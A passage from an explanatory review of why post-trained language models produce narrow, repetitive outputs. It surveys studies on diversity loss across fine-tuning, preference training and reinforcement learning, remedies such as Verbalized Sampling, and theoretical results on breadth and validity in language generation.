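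Pass@k can also reward luck. Every answer on the AIME, an American mathematics competition often used to test models, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem have about a 64% chance of including the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen et al., 2025) therefore counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By that measure, the trained models it tested kept their advantage at large k.

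Even without lucky guesses, a low score at large k doesn't prove that the model can no longer find a solution. If the trained model in the example solved the second problem once in 10,000 attempts, all 256 attempts would still fail about 97% of the time. These studies used relatively small open models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how reinforcement learning has affected the leading models of 2026.

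### How much narrowing is well established?

The evidence of narrow outputs is strongest for short, open-ended requests to post-trained chat models. One answer often dominates when a model is asked to name a tree, pick a city or write a metaphor, including in models released in 2026. This also holds when people or models label the answers by content, so the conclusion doesn't depend on embeddings.

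Different models' answers are also probably more alike than the shared prompt alone would explain, but the size of that effect is uncertain without human answers to the same prompts. For longer writing, the clearest evidence is that people's texts become more alike when models rewrite them. Language models are not narrower than people on every task, since some produce more varied code than people do. Researchers still dispute how reinforcement learning affects the range of problems a model can solve. Nearly all of these results concern answers that have become rare, and few show that a model has lost an answer completely.

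## What narrows language models, and can it be undone?

Most of the narrow models in the previous section were assistants, so post-training is the obvious place to look for the cause. It usually has three stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model to imitate example responses. Preference training then uses pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely, often through direct preference optimization (DPO). Finally, reinforcement learning rewards the model for good answers it generates.

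### Where the variety disappears

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much diversity was lost at each stage in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after every stage. The study tested 13 of these models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks ranging from code to fiction. Each model answered every prompt 16 times, and the main measure of diversity was the average embedding distance between its answers.

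All the models started from the same base model but followed one of three paths:

- The Think models first learned from about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning, all written by two other models.
- The Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model and then learned from about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without the reasoning.
- The RL-Zero models skipped the first two stages and had only reinforcement learning.

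The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Path | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

DPO reduced diversity by 23 points in the Instruct models but only 4 in the Think models, which had little diversity left. The Instruct path began with a model whose diversity had fallen to 38% of the base level, and fine-tuning on broader data raised it to 62%. The two paths differ in several ways, so we can't attribute the difference between them to the number of sources alone.

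Varied wording can hide a loss of diversity in content. In fiction, the Think models' vocabulary became much more varied than the base model's, while the embedding distance between their stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. On grade-school math problems, the base model was right on 56% of attempts and the Think model on 93%, and a model that makes fewer errors gives fewer different answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore remeasured diversity among correct answers only. For one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the drop remained, so nearly all of it came from removing wrong programs. More of the drop remained for math (57% to 64%) and for instructions about format (83%).

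Skipping the early stages is an unattractive fix. The RL-Zero models kept most of their diversity but solved only 50% to 61% of the math problems. In fiction, a judging model picked the Think and Instruct stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time, but picked the RL-Zero stories over the base model's only about half the time.

### Imitating narrow examples

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest losses of diversity in Olmo 3, even though it involves no reward. This is probably because the fine-tuning examples lack variety, so a model that imitates them well produces less varied outputs.

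Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tested this with sets of about 200,000 short stories each, spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary fine-tuning, models trained on more topics wrote stories on a wider range of topics.

*NoveltyBench* found that larger assistants are often less varied, and this also helps explain why. Springer and colleagues compared base models with their official instruction-tuned versions, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and had another model label each story's genre, location, main character and five other features. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones. In separate training runs, the models that fitted the fine-tuning examples most closely were the least varied, and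 adding more examples reduced variety. Larger models can fit the examples more closely, so they reproduce the examples' narrowness more faithfully.

### The best solution under a reward

Reinforcement learning can narrow a model for a different reason. Developers usually combine the reward with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, since a model trained on reward alone may stop writing sensible text. Training then tries to maximize

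average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model's distribution over answers to a prompt, π is the trained model's distribution, and β is the strength of the penalty.

At the best possible π, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This means that r(y) − β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] must have the same value for every answer y, where r(y) is the reward. Rearranging gives the optimum:

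π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

DPO has the same optimum, although it learns directly from pairs of responses and needs no separate reward model.

Suppose a prompt has three good answers, A, B and C, with slightly different rewards:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Probability in the starting model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Optimum with β = 1 | 53.5% | 29.0% | 17.5% |
| Optimum with β = 0.1 | 78.4% | 17.3% | 4.2% |
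| Optimum with β = 0.05 | 91.9% | 7.5% | 0.7% |

With β = 0.05, the probabilities go from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. All three answers are still possible, so the support hasn't changed. But C is now about 30 times rarer, and a set of ten samples will miss it 93% of the time.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this formula, and both are right because they concern different kinds of collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents the formula as a guarantee against mode collapse, because every answer the starting model can give keeps a nonzero probability. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude that the objective itself specifies collapse, in the sense that probability concentrates on a few answers, so better optimization won't prevent it.

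The concentration can be extreme. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, if two answers start out equally likely, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward one about 10^43 times more probable. The other answer still has nonzero probability, but the model will practically never produce it.

When two answers have equal rewards, the optimum keeps the ratio of their probabilities in the starting model, whatever β is. Equal rewards are typical in math training, where every correct answer earns 1 and every incorrect one earns 0. If the starting model produces one correct solution 99 times as often as another, so does the optimum. The objective then preserves existing narrowness without adding to it, so "designed to mode collapse" fits best when rewards differ and β is small.

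Since KL(P‖G) punishes missing outputs severely, reversing the penalty to KL(π₀‖π) might look like a solution. The optimum is then

π(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. In the example with β = 0.05, this gives 84%, 12% and 4%. That is somewhat broader, but A still dominates.

### How one answer pulls ahead

The optimum doesn't explain everything that happens in training. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model to write either 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both equally. Across several penalty strengths, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model preferred. Equal rewards should have left the ratio of 1s to 2s unchanged, so unless the starting model already wrote almost nothing but 1, the training process must have contributed to the collapse.

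Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the practice of maximizing average reward. They consider a model that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes and improves by small steps in the direction that raises average reward fastest. An outcome's advantage, a, is its reward minus the current average. For any two outcomes i and j with probabilities p_i and p_j,

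d/dt ln(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

Each outcome's update is its advantage times its current probability, so common outcomes get larger updates. Suppose one correct answer has probability 40%, another has 20%, and a wrong answer has the remaining 40%. The average reward is 0.6, and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4. The more common correct answer gets an update of 0.16 and the other gets 0.08, so the gap between them grows even though both are equally good.

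Sinha and colleagues go too far in concluding that collapse is inevitable, even with equal rewards and any regularization. If every outcome has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the probabilities don't change. In the example, the good answers' advantages shrink as the wrong answer disappears, falling to 0.01 when its probability reaches 1%, so the gap between the good answers grows much more slowly. A KL penalty also changes the objective, and its optimum preserves the original ratio between equally rewarded answers. The RL-Zero models are a practical counterexample, since they kept 93% of their diversity at ordinary training lengths. The equation does identify a real bias toward whichever good answer is already more likely.

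Their remedy is to divide each reward by how often the outcome appears in the current batch. The model can then converge to probabilities proportional to the rewards, which would give A, B and C 37%, 33% and 30%. In a test with four equally good endpoints on a grid, a standard algorithm found one and the modified version found all four. For text, this target has the weakness that many poor answers can together outweigh an excellent one. If one excellent answer has a reward of 1 and 1,000 poor ones have a reward of 0.1 each, the excellent answer gets only about 1% of the probability.

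### Raters who prefer familiar text

Human ratings can lead to different rewards for equally good answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people tend to favor text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this *typicality bias* and connect it to older findings in psychology, such as the tendency to like things more after seeing them often.

Their model uses the base model's log-probability as a measure of how typical a text is. Apart from noise, the reward is

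r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π₀(y),

where r_true is the answer's actual quality and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β).

If α is above zero, the exponent on π₀ is above one, which makes common answers more likely at the expense of rare ones. Suppose A, B and C are now equally good, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.05. The exponent is then 5, and the probabilities become 92%, 7% and 1%. A mild preference for familiar text has almost exactly the same effect here as the differences in quality had before.

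To test for the bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for both correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, each with a margin of 0.07.

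This is good evidence that raters favor typical text, but less clear evidence that the preference is a bias. Typical text may be clearer or better organized, which a correctness rating doesn't measure. The estimates also use average log-probability per token and HelpSteer's rating scale, so we can't combine them with a value of β from another training run to predict how much a model will narrow.

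Typicality bias also can't explain losses that occur before preference training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured the diversity of poems by Tulu 3, another model family with published intermediate versions. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the loss therefore came before preference training, which then cut the remaining diversity by about half. If typicality bias caused much of that second loss, the bias would be a systematic version of the false labels that weaken the theorem on negative examples.

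### Asking for several answers at once

If training narrows a model's answers to one prompt, a different prompt may still produce varied answers. In Verbalized Sampling, the user asks the model for several answers in one response, each with a probability. For example, a user might ask for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, and can also ask for only unlikely ones.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues reason that the most likely response to a request for one joke is a stereotypical joke, while the most likely list of jokes with probabilities resembles the range of jokes in the pretraining data. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a list of US states with probabilities, its average probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in a large pretraining corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12. Direct requests kept producing a few states, such as California and Texas.

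In creative writing, the method raised embedding-based diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of direct requests. Human raters also compared pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

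For jokes, a plain list gave nearly all the improvement. For poems and stories, the probabilities seem to have helped more.

The extra variety can be useful in training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had models write 1,000 math problems with each method and fine-tuned smaller models on them. The smaller models' average accuracy on three math tests was 32.8% without this training. It fell to 30.6% with the repetitive problems that came from asking for one at a time, but rose to 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with Verbalized Sampling.

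The method makes the model generate five answers even when the user wants only one, and quality falls if the list is too long. The basic prompt also made creative writing somewhat worse, especially for less capable models. More elaborate prompts, such as asking the model to reason first, avoided this in the larger models, which also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as the smaller ones. The method didn't reduce factual accuracy or safety.

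The probabilities in Verbalized Sampling may matter less than its name suggests. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with a prompt that asks for all the answers, on simple questions with many correct answers. The table gives the share of correct answers covered after 50 answers.

| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for all answers | 88.6% | 89.8% |
| The same, with probabilities | 89.8% | 84.3% |
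| Ask for all answers in the system prompt | 72.0% | 68.1% |
| Original Verbalized Sampling, also in the system prompt | 79.2% | 68.6% |

The original method did clearly worse than the plain request, but most of the gap seems to come from putting the instruction in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before a user's message), since the plain request also did badly there. Adding probabilities helped Llama in both positions, but for GPT-4o it made almost no difference in one and hurt in the other. For questions like these, the benefit seems to come from asking for many answers in one request.

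### Were the missing answers ever lost?

After DPO, Tulu 3's poems had a diversity score of 10.8% with direct requests and about 30% with Verbalized Sampling, which is two thirds of the base model's score. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so post-training had mostly preserved its ability to write varied poems but made it unlikely to do so when asked directly.

A third of the diversity was still missing, however, and a diversity score can't show whether the recovered poems are the kinds the base model wrote. Springer and colleagues also tried asking models to brainstorm first or to write several different stories in one conversation. Both methods increased variety, but neither restored it to the base model's level.

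Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers can't solve the problem without changing the models' weights, but their experiment is narrower than that conclusion. They made the Think models answer without reasoning first. The answers remained about as similar as before, while accuracy on the math problems fell by 18%. This makes the reasoning format an unlikely cause of the narrowing, but the experiment didn't test prompts that ask for many answers.

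Prompting can also fail almost completely. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) took six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism, and trained one copy of a model toward the values on each side. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable actions, one for each side. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on example answers, then repeated the experiment with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and with reinforcement learning on Llama.

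With fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, which training had left out. This narrow default could be harmless if users could override it, but as training continued, the models increasingly chose the trained side even when a prompt described the opposite principle and told them to follow it. Weakening the KL penalty in DPO and reinforcement learning had the same effect. The models' ability to argue for the other side in free-form answers lasted longer, but it eventually declined too.

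Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models were refusing to follow the instruction or could no longer identify which action fitted it. They showed the models a principle and asked only which action matched. On most questions where the instruction failed, the model also couldn't identify the matching action.

Even this loss was easy to reverse. The final Llama models scored near zero on both tests. After a little fine-tuning on matching questions alone, they scored above 90% on new questions in both tests and mostly kept their trained default. The two kinds of prompt have similar wording, so some of the improvement may be transfer between similar tasks. Still, the quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had left the knowledge in place but made it hard to reach. That training was far more one-sided than a normal assistant's, so the experiment shows that such a loss is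 possible but doesn't measure how steerable current assistants are.

### Training for variety and quality

Several groups have tried to prevent the loss of diversity during training. Springer and colleagues separate the choice of what to write about from the skill of writing it well. They label the pretraining documents with short tags for features such as topic, location and characters, so that the base model learns to produce varied tags before text. In post-training, the model sees the tags but gets almost no training on predicting them, so it learns to write better responses for given tags while its choice of tags stays roughly the same. Given a prompt, the model first generates tags and then an answer that fits them.

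| Model size (parameters) | Story diversity: base | Ordinary fine-tuning | With tags | Average benchmark accuracy: ordinary / tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 53.1% / 54.5% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 57.7% / 56.6% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 62.4% / 62.3% |

For the largest model, the method closed about 85% of the diversity gap with almost no change in accuracy. The gain depends on writing tags before answering, since the same model's diversity was only 7.01 when it skipped that step. Developers can't simply add the method to an existing model, because the 1-billion-parameter version reached a diversity of only 7.06 without tags in pretraining. The method has not yet been shown to work at the size of a commercial assistant.

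GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. They set a threshold for a good answer and give rarer good answers just enough extra reward to make all good answers equally likely at the optimum. For A, B and C with β = 0.05 and a threshold of 0.8, the new rewards are 1.000, 1.026 and 1.046, and each answer gets a probability of one third. The drawback is that differences in quality above the threshold no longer count, so C becomes as likely as A.

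In their test on creative prompts, ordinary reinforcement learning produced about 3.9 distinct answers, and the two versions of the new method produced 4.1 and 4.6. Scores from a separate reward model also rose, from about 1.3 to between 1.5 and 1.6. But embedding-based diversity didn't improve. The starting model already gave 4.0 distinct answers, so there was little collapse to correct.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains one model to play several numbered roles. Six roles answer the same prompt, and each answer earns a reward for differing from the most similar of the other five. An answer gets this reward only if its quality passes a threshold based on the starting model's answers to the same prompt, so the model can't earn it with answers that are merely strange. Users can leave out the role number when they want one ordinary answer.

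When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, while the starting model, Qwen3-8B, named 18. On four sets of open-ended tasks, the trained model's embedding-based diversity was about 2.6 times the starting level, and its average accuracy on seven general tests rose by 10.3 percentage points. The count of shades is more convincing evidence of variety than the embedding score, because the training reward also uses embedding distance.

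For opinions, Dierking and colleagues propose that developers decide how often each view should appear. Training then maximizes reward while penalizing departures from that mix. At the optimum, the penalty changes how often each view appears, but not the relative probabilities of answers within each view. In two small tests, the method moved the model's answers closer to the chosen mix while training strengthened a preference on a different issue.

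The simplest remedy is further fine-tuning on varied human answers, which brought all four models in the survey experiments by Skobelev and colleagues close to the human level of variety. Fine-tuning on more instruction examples reduced variety, but in both cases the models moved toward the variety of their training data, which was low in the instruction examples and higher in the survey answers.

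Training on small samples can leave a model slightly too narrow, even if errors cancel out on average across models. Suppose people split evenly between yes and no, and half of the models trained on small samples learn a 60–40 split while the other half learn 40–60. The average is right, but two answers from any one model match 52% of the time instead of 50%. A model that starts out too varied can err in the other direction. Skobelev and colleagues found both kinds of error when they trained small models on artificial languages with known probabilities, and more data reduced both.

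## Do the theorems describe what real models do?

Ganju and colleagues begin by criticizing earlier theory. They write that most definitions of breadth lead to strong negative results, which suggest that every generator will eventually shrink to "a tiny sliver of the target language". They accept that mode collapse is a real concern, but call this prediction "perhaps increasingly out of step with empirical reality".

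Their only source for the claim that collapse has become rare is the paper on Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues wrote to explain why post-training collapses language models and to offer a partial remedy. Even with that remedy, Tulu 3's poems reached only about two thirds of the base model's diversity, so the citation can't support the claim. *PRISM* (October 2026) still starts from the observation that post-trained models concentrate on a small set of familiar answers.

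The citation does support the narrower claim that a collapsed model can still produce much of what it leaves out. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also tested models on 40 questions such as "Name a US state", each with at least 20 correct answers, and collected 100 responses per question with each method. Verbalized Sampling increased the share of correct answers that appeared, while nearly all responses remained correct. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* provides stronger evidence of the same kind. When asked for up to 1,000 answers to simple questions, Llama 8B and GPT-4o covered between 91% and 98% of the correct ones, depending on the prompt. The correct answers were short lists of familiar facts, but the models clearly weren't limited to a tiny part of them.

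"Tiny sliver" also overstates what the early theorems showed. They ruled out only complete or nearly complete coverage, which is compatible with the later one-half guarantee. Severe collapse returned when Ganju and colleagues added deadlines, so there is the same question of whether their own theorem describes real models.

### Why the theorems might apply

The theorists have good reason to think their results matter in practice, because the impossibility result for full breadth applies to programs that generate text one token at a time, as today's language models do. Kalavasis and colleagues add that most of their results extend to generators that respond to prompts.

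*Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* generalizes the argument. The generation game doesn't limit computing power, so its impossibility results are "architecture-independent" and come from incomplete information alone. On the blocks, for example, a network of any size can't tell L^6 from L^∞ while every example it has seen belongs to both.

The theorems concern generators that must succeed on every language in a collection, while a deployed model has to succeed on only one. A generator designed for L^∞ alone can easily cover it, and its errors on L^6 don't matter if L^6 is never the target. To apply the theorems to a real model, we would have to know which alternatives its training data leave open and whether the true target is one of the hard cases, and we can't learn either from the theorems.

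### How training differs from the game

Full breadth is still impossible when examples are drawn at random, but the proof uses a distribution chosen to mislead each generator. Nobody chooses a training corpus to make a particular model fail. Human text is similar to these distributions in that it contains many rare facts, which even a huge corpus may include only once or not at all, but that doesn't make it the worst possible distribution for any particular model.

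The theorems also describe what happens as the examples continue forever, with no bound on how late a generator may make its last error. A model trained on ten trillion tokens could be before or after its last error. So measuring one trained model can't refute a theorem about the limit, and the theorem alone can't explain the measurement.

Another difference is that real models don't stop making errors. Panigrahi and colleagues cite this as their reason for studying generators that err forever at a limited rate. They also point out that an error rate depends on how we count. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 990 are the same correct string and the other ten are errors, all different. Its error rate is 1%, but ten of its eleven distinct answers are wrong. A narrow model can therefore look accurate by repeating a safe answer.

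The theorems and tests of real models also differ in what they count as an error. Kalavasis and colleagues don't count a falsehood copied from the training data or an arithmetic mistake as a hallucination, but a factual test of a deployed model would mark both as wrong. They also asked how much of the target's probability a generator must miss if it may hallucinate at a given rate, which would be the most useful question in practice. The density results answer a related question for generators that eventually stop making errors, and they count strings instead of weighting them by probability.

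Theory and practice differ most on feedback. In the theorems, the obstacle to breadth is that a generator sees only correct examples, and labeled errors remove that obstacle. Pretraining data consists almost entirely of examples to imitate, yet base models are broad and make many mistakes. Most of the narrowing happens in post-training, and preference training often adds to it even though its labels mark which answers are worse. False labels could explain why preference training has the opposite of the effect the theorem suggests, but the cause would then be incorrect feedback rather than the missing feedback in the theorems.

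### A softmax model can produce every string

The theorems define collapse by a generator's support, and an ordinary language model has the largest support possible. At each step, the network gives every token i a score z_i. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

An exponential is always positive, so every token has a probability above zero, including the marker that ends the text. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the scores at each step differ by at most B, no token's probability can be lower than e^(−B)/V. A string of n tokens, counting the end marker, then has a probability of at least

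(e^(−B)/V)^n.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and scores that differ by at most 20, this minimum is about 10^(−137) for a ten-token string. That probability is above zero, though too small for anyone to ever see such a string.

The model's support therefore contains every finite string, including every unseen string of any target language, so the model has breadth as Kalavasis and colleagues define it. The support also contains every string outside the target, so the model never achieves validity. A model fails validity whether it makes one error in a trillion answers or is always wrong.

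This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because the model has breadth but not validity. Pretraining favors this outcome, since the loss would be infinite if the model gave zero probability to any text in the training data. But the theorem then can't explain why models keep answering "oak", since the other trees still have a low but nonzero probability.

In practice, computers round extremely small probabilities to zero, and commercial services limit the length of an answer. A length limit leaves only finitely many possible outputs, so the model can't cover an infinite language. These details complicate the claim of full support, but they are unrelated to avoiding errors.

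### What changes when sampling cuts off unlikely tokens

Many services sample only from the more likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the highest token probability. These methods give the excluded tokens probability zero, so a model can collapse in the theorists' sense.

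A cut-off doesn't guarantee validity, because it selects tokens by probability, not by whether they lead to a good answer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues show this with a story by Qwen3.5-35B that begins with "In". The 201st most likely next token, "Obsidian", led to a story that the judging model gave the top score of 10. So did "Darth", which ranked 35,007th. The 43rd token, "edible", led to a story beginning "Inedible, the clock on the wall", which scored 8, below the threshold of 9 for a valid continuation. Keeping only the top 100 tokens would exclude the two valid continuations and keep the invalid one.

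The losses multiply over a long text. For 95% of 100-step texts to be valid, about 99.95% of the choices at each step must be valid on average. If a cut-off this strict requires discarding a fifth of the valid continuations at each of 50 steps, the model can still produce only 0.8 to the 50th power, or about 0.0014%, of the valid texts.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove the general version of this result. If valid and invalid tokens are mixed together at many steps, any cut-off that keeps the whole text valid with high probability preserves a share of valid texts that shrinks exponentially with the number of such steps. Requiring validity can then reduce a model to a "tiny sliver" of what it should be able to produce.

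Unlike in the generation game, the losses here come from poor ranking. A model that ranked every valid token above every invalid one could avoid them with a suitable cut-off, and Llama 3.1 8B already ranks tokens this way when it names a US state. The result is a limit on what sampling rules can do when a model ranks tokens poorly, and it doesn't imply that every model must do so.

### How many examples would a generator need?

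The impossibility theorem doesn't apply if the number of candidate languages is finite, as it is when we only consider languages with a grammar below a certain length. Every finite collection satisfies Angluin's condition, so a generator can eventually achieve full breadth without errors. But it may need an impractically large number of examples, even if its output only has to be valid.

In *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) study how many different examples guarantee that a generator's next output is correct, whatever the target is. The number depends on how many strings the candidates share. Suppose several candidates have only m strings in common, and the adversary shows all m. Any new string is missing from at least one of these candidates and is an error if that candidate is the target, so m examples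 aren't enough.

One example uses sequences of the symbols 1 to 10. The first language allows each odd symbol at most once and requires each even symbol at least once. The second language swaps the rules for odd and even symbols. Both languages are infinite, but they share only the sequences that contain every symbol exactly once, of which there are 10!, or 3,628,800. After seeing all of these, a generator still can't be sure that any new sequence it produces is correct. With 20 symbols, the number of shared sequences rises to about 2.4 × 10^18, although the rules for either language still fit on a few lines.

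Other kinds of language are worse:

- For regular languages, the number of examples can grow doubly exponentially with the number of candidates. In one construction, eight languages that small automata can recognize require more than 2^256 examples, or about 10^77.
- For context-free languages, which include the nested structures of most programming languages, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient number of examples, even for just two grammars. Arenas and colleagues turn any computer program into two grammars that share exactly 2^t strings if the program halts after t steps. A method for calculating the number would therefore also determine whether any program ever halts.
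- Pattern languages contain every string that fits a template, such as any word written twice. They satisfy Angluin's condition, so full breadth is possible in the limit. Yet two patterns can still require more than 2^n examples, where the longer pattern has 44n symbols.

These barriers also make the positive theorems less informative about real models. A guarantee that some generator can cover half of any target has little practical use if the generator first needs 10^77 examples. Language models write valid text after far fewer, so their success must depend on something that worst-case theory leaves out. Arenas and colleagues suggest that the languages that models encounter may have only small finite overlaps, so fewer examples would be enough.

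Even that wouldn't guarantee breadth. On the blocks, a generator needs no examples to produce correct numbers, but it can't achieve full breadth. A model could also need many examples to produce valid output without having difficulty covering the language.

### Does avoiding errors cost breadth?

In the theorems, a generator leaves out a correct string because its examples don't rule out that the string is wrong. This explanation fits poorly with the clearest cases of narrow output. A model that answers "oak" would take almost no risk by answering "maple" instead. The tests with long lists also show that models can name nearly all the correct answers to simple questions when asked, so lack of evidence doesn't explain their narrow choices when they give only one.

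Temperature seems to offer better support. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a review, describes creativity and factuality as fundamentally at odds, because raising the temperature or top-p increases diversity but makes a model less reliable. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found such a trade-off in their tests. But changing a fixed model's temperature is only one way of adding variety, so these results don't show that every way must also add errors.

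Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tested a sampler that chose the first two tokens of each answer only from tokens that a judging model had labeled as leading to valid text. It sampled the rest of the answer normally. For the other methods, the table gives the highest diversity they reached with at least 80% validity.

| Sampling method | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|
| Only tokens labeled valid | 0.40 |
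| Top-k | 0.33 |
| Min-p | 0.29 |
| Top-p | 0.25 |
| No cut-off | 0.25 |

The scores had large standard deviations, from 0.11 to 0.15, so the smaller differences may not mean much. Still, better information about validity seems to have made the output more varied, which agrees with the theorem that negative examples make breadth possible.

However, the judge that supplied that information was a version of Qwen3.5-35B, the same model that wrote the stories beginning with "In", and it agreed with human judgments about 81% of the time. A model can therefore identify many good continuations that it almost never produces, whereas the generator in the theorems has no way to identify them.

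Fine-tuning for factual accuracy comes closer to a causal test. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) trained Qwen 3 4B on 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and varied how many of the claims in the answers the model already knew. Training only on known claims reduced hallucination, but the model made fewer correct claims and refused more questions. With an even mix of known and unknown claims, it made more correct claims, but a smaller share of its claims were correct.

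This experiment is the best evidence that avoiding errors has a drawback, which here is that the answers contain less correct information. The cause resembles the one in the theorems, since the model includes less in its answers when it is uncertain. The experiment doesn't show whether repeated answers to the same question also become more alike.

Other results suggest that accuracy and narrowness can be largely independent. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) found that ordinary DPO often increased hallucination, for example from 11% to 15% in Llama-3.2-1B. The study did not report diversity, but DPO reduced diversity in other models, Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 Instruct. If it also narrowed the Llama model, that model became both narrower and less accurate, much as collapsed GANs could produce repetitive nonsense.

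In the same study, a version of DPO that accounts for factual accuracy reduced hallucination, and six of the seven models stayed as helpful as before or became more helpful. The seventh, Qwen3-8B, had the largest drop in hallucination and became slightly less helpful.

Training for accuracy could also make a model's output less varied indirectly, through the choice of training examples. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) selected training text using either the model's own beliefs or an external check of the facts. The text selected using the model's beliefs compressed at most about 5% better, a sign that it was slightly more repetitive. This figure describes the training text, and the fine-tuned model's answers could be more or less varied than that text.

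*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) tried the reverse, training models to give more varied answers to factual questions. It measured semantic entropy, which is high when a model's repeated answers have many different meanings. The training raised semantic entropy overall, but raised it more on questions where the model was hallucinating. Some of the original lack of variety had therefore been hiding errors, because a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer looks certain. These models repeated false answers, unlike the cautious generator in the theorems, which repeats answers because they are sure to be valid.

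No published experiment seems to have trained language models on formal languages to test the breadth theorems directly. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* used a similar method, fine-tuning models on 10,000 invented biographies to control how often each fact appeared. But it tested the link between rare facts, calibration and hallucination, and its main measures don't include how many true statements a model can still produce.

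The blocks would allow a more direct test. Researchers could train small models on numbers from many of the languages L^j and from L^∞, then show each model a sample that fits both L^6 and L^∞. They could train some more strongly against errors and measure how much of L^∞ they still cover. They could also train a second group without L^∞, which makes the collection identifiable. If training against errors reduced coverage much more in the first group than in the second, even with equally varied training examples, that would be evidence that the uncertainty in the theorems can narrow a real model's output.
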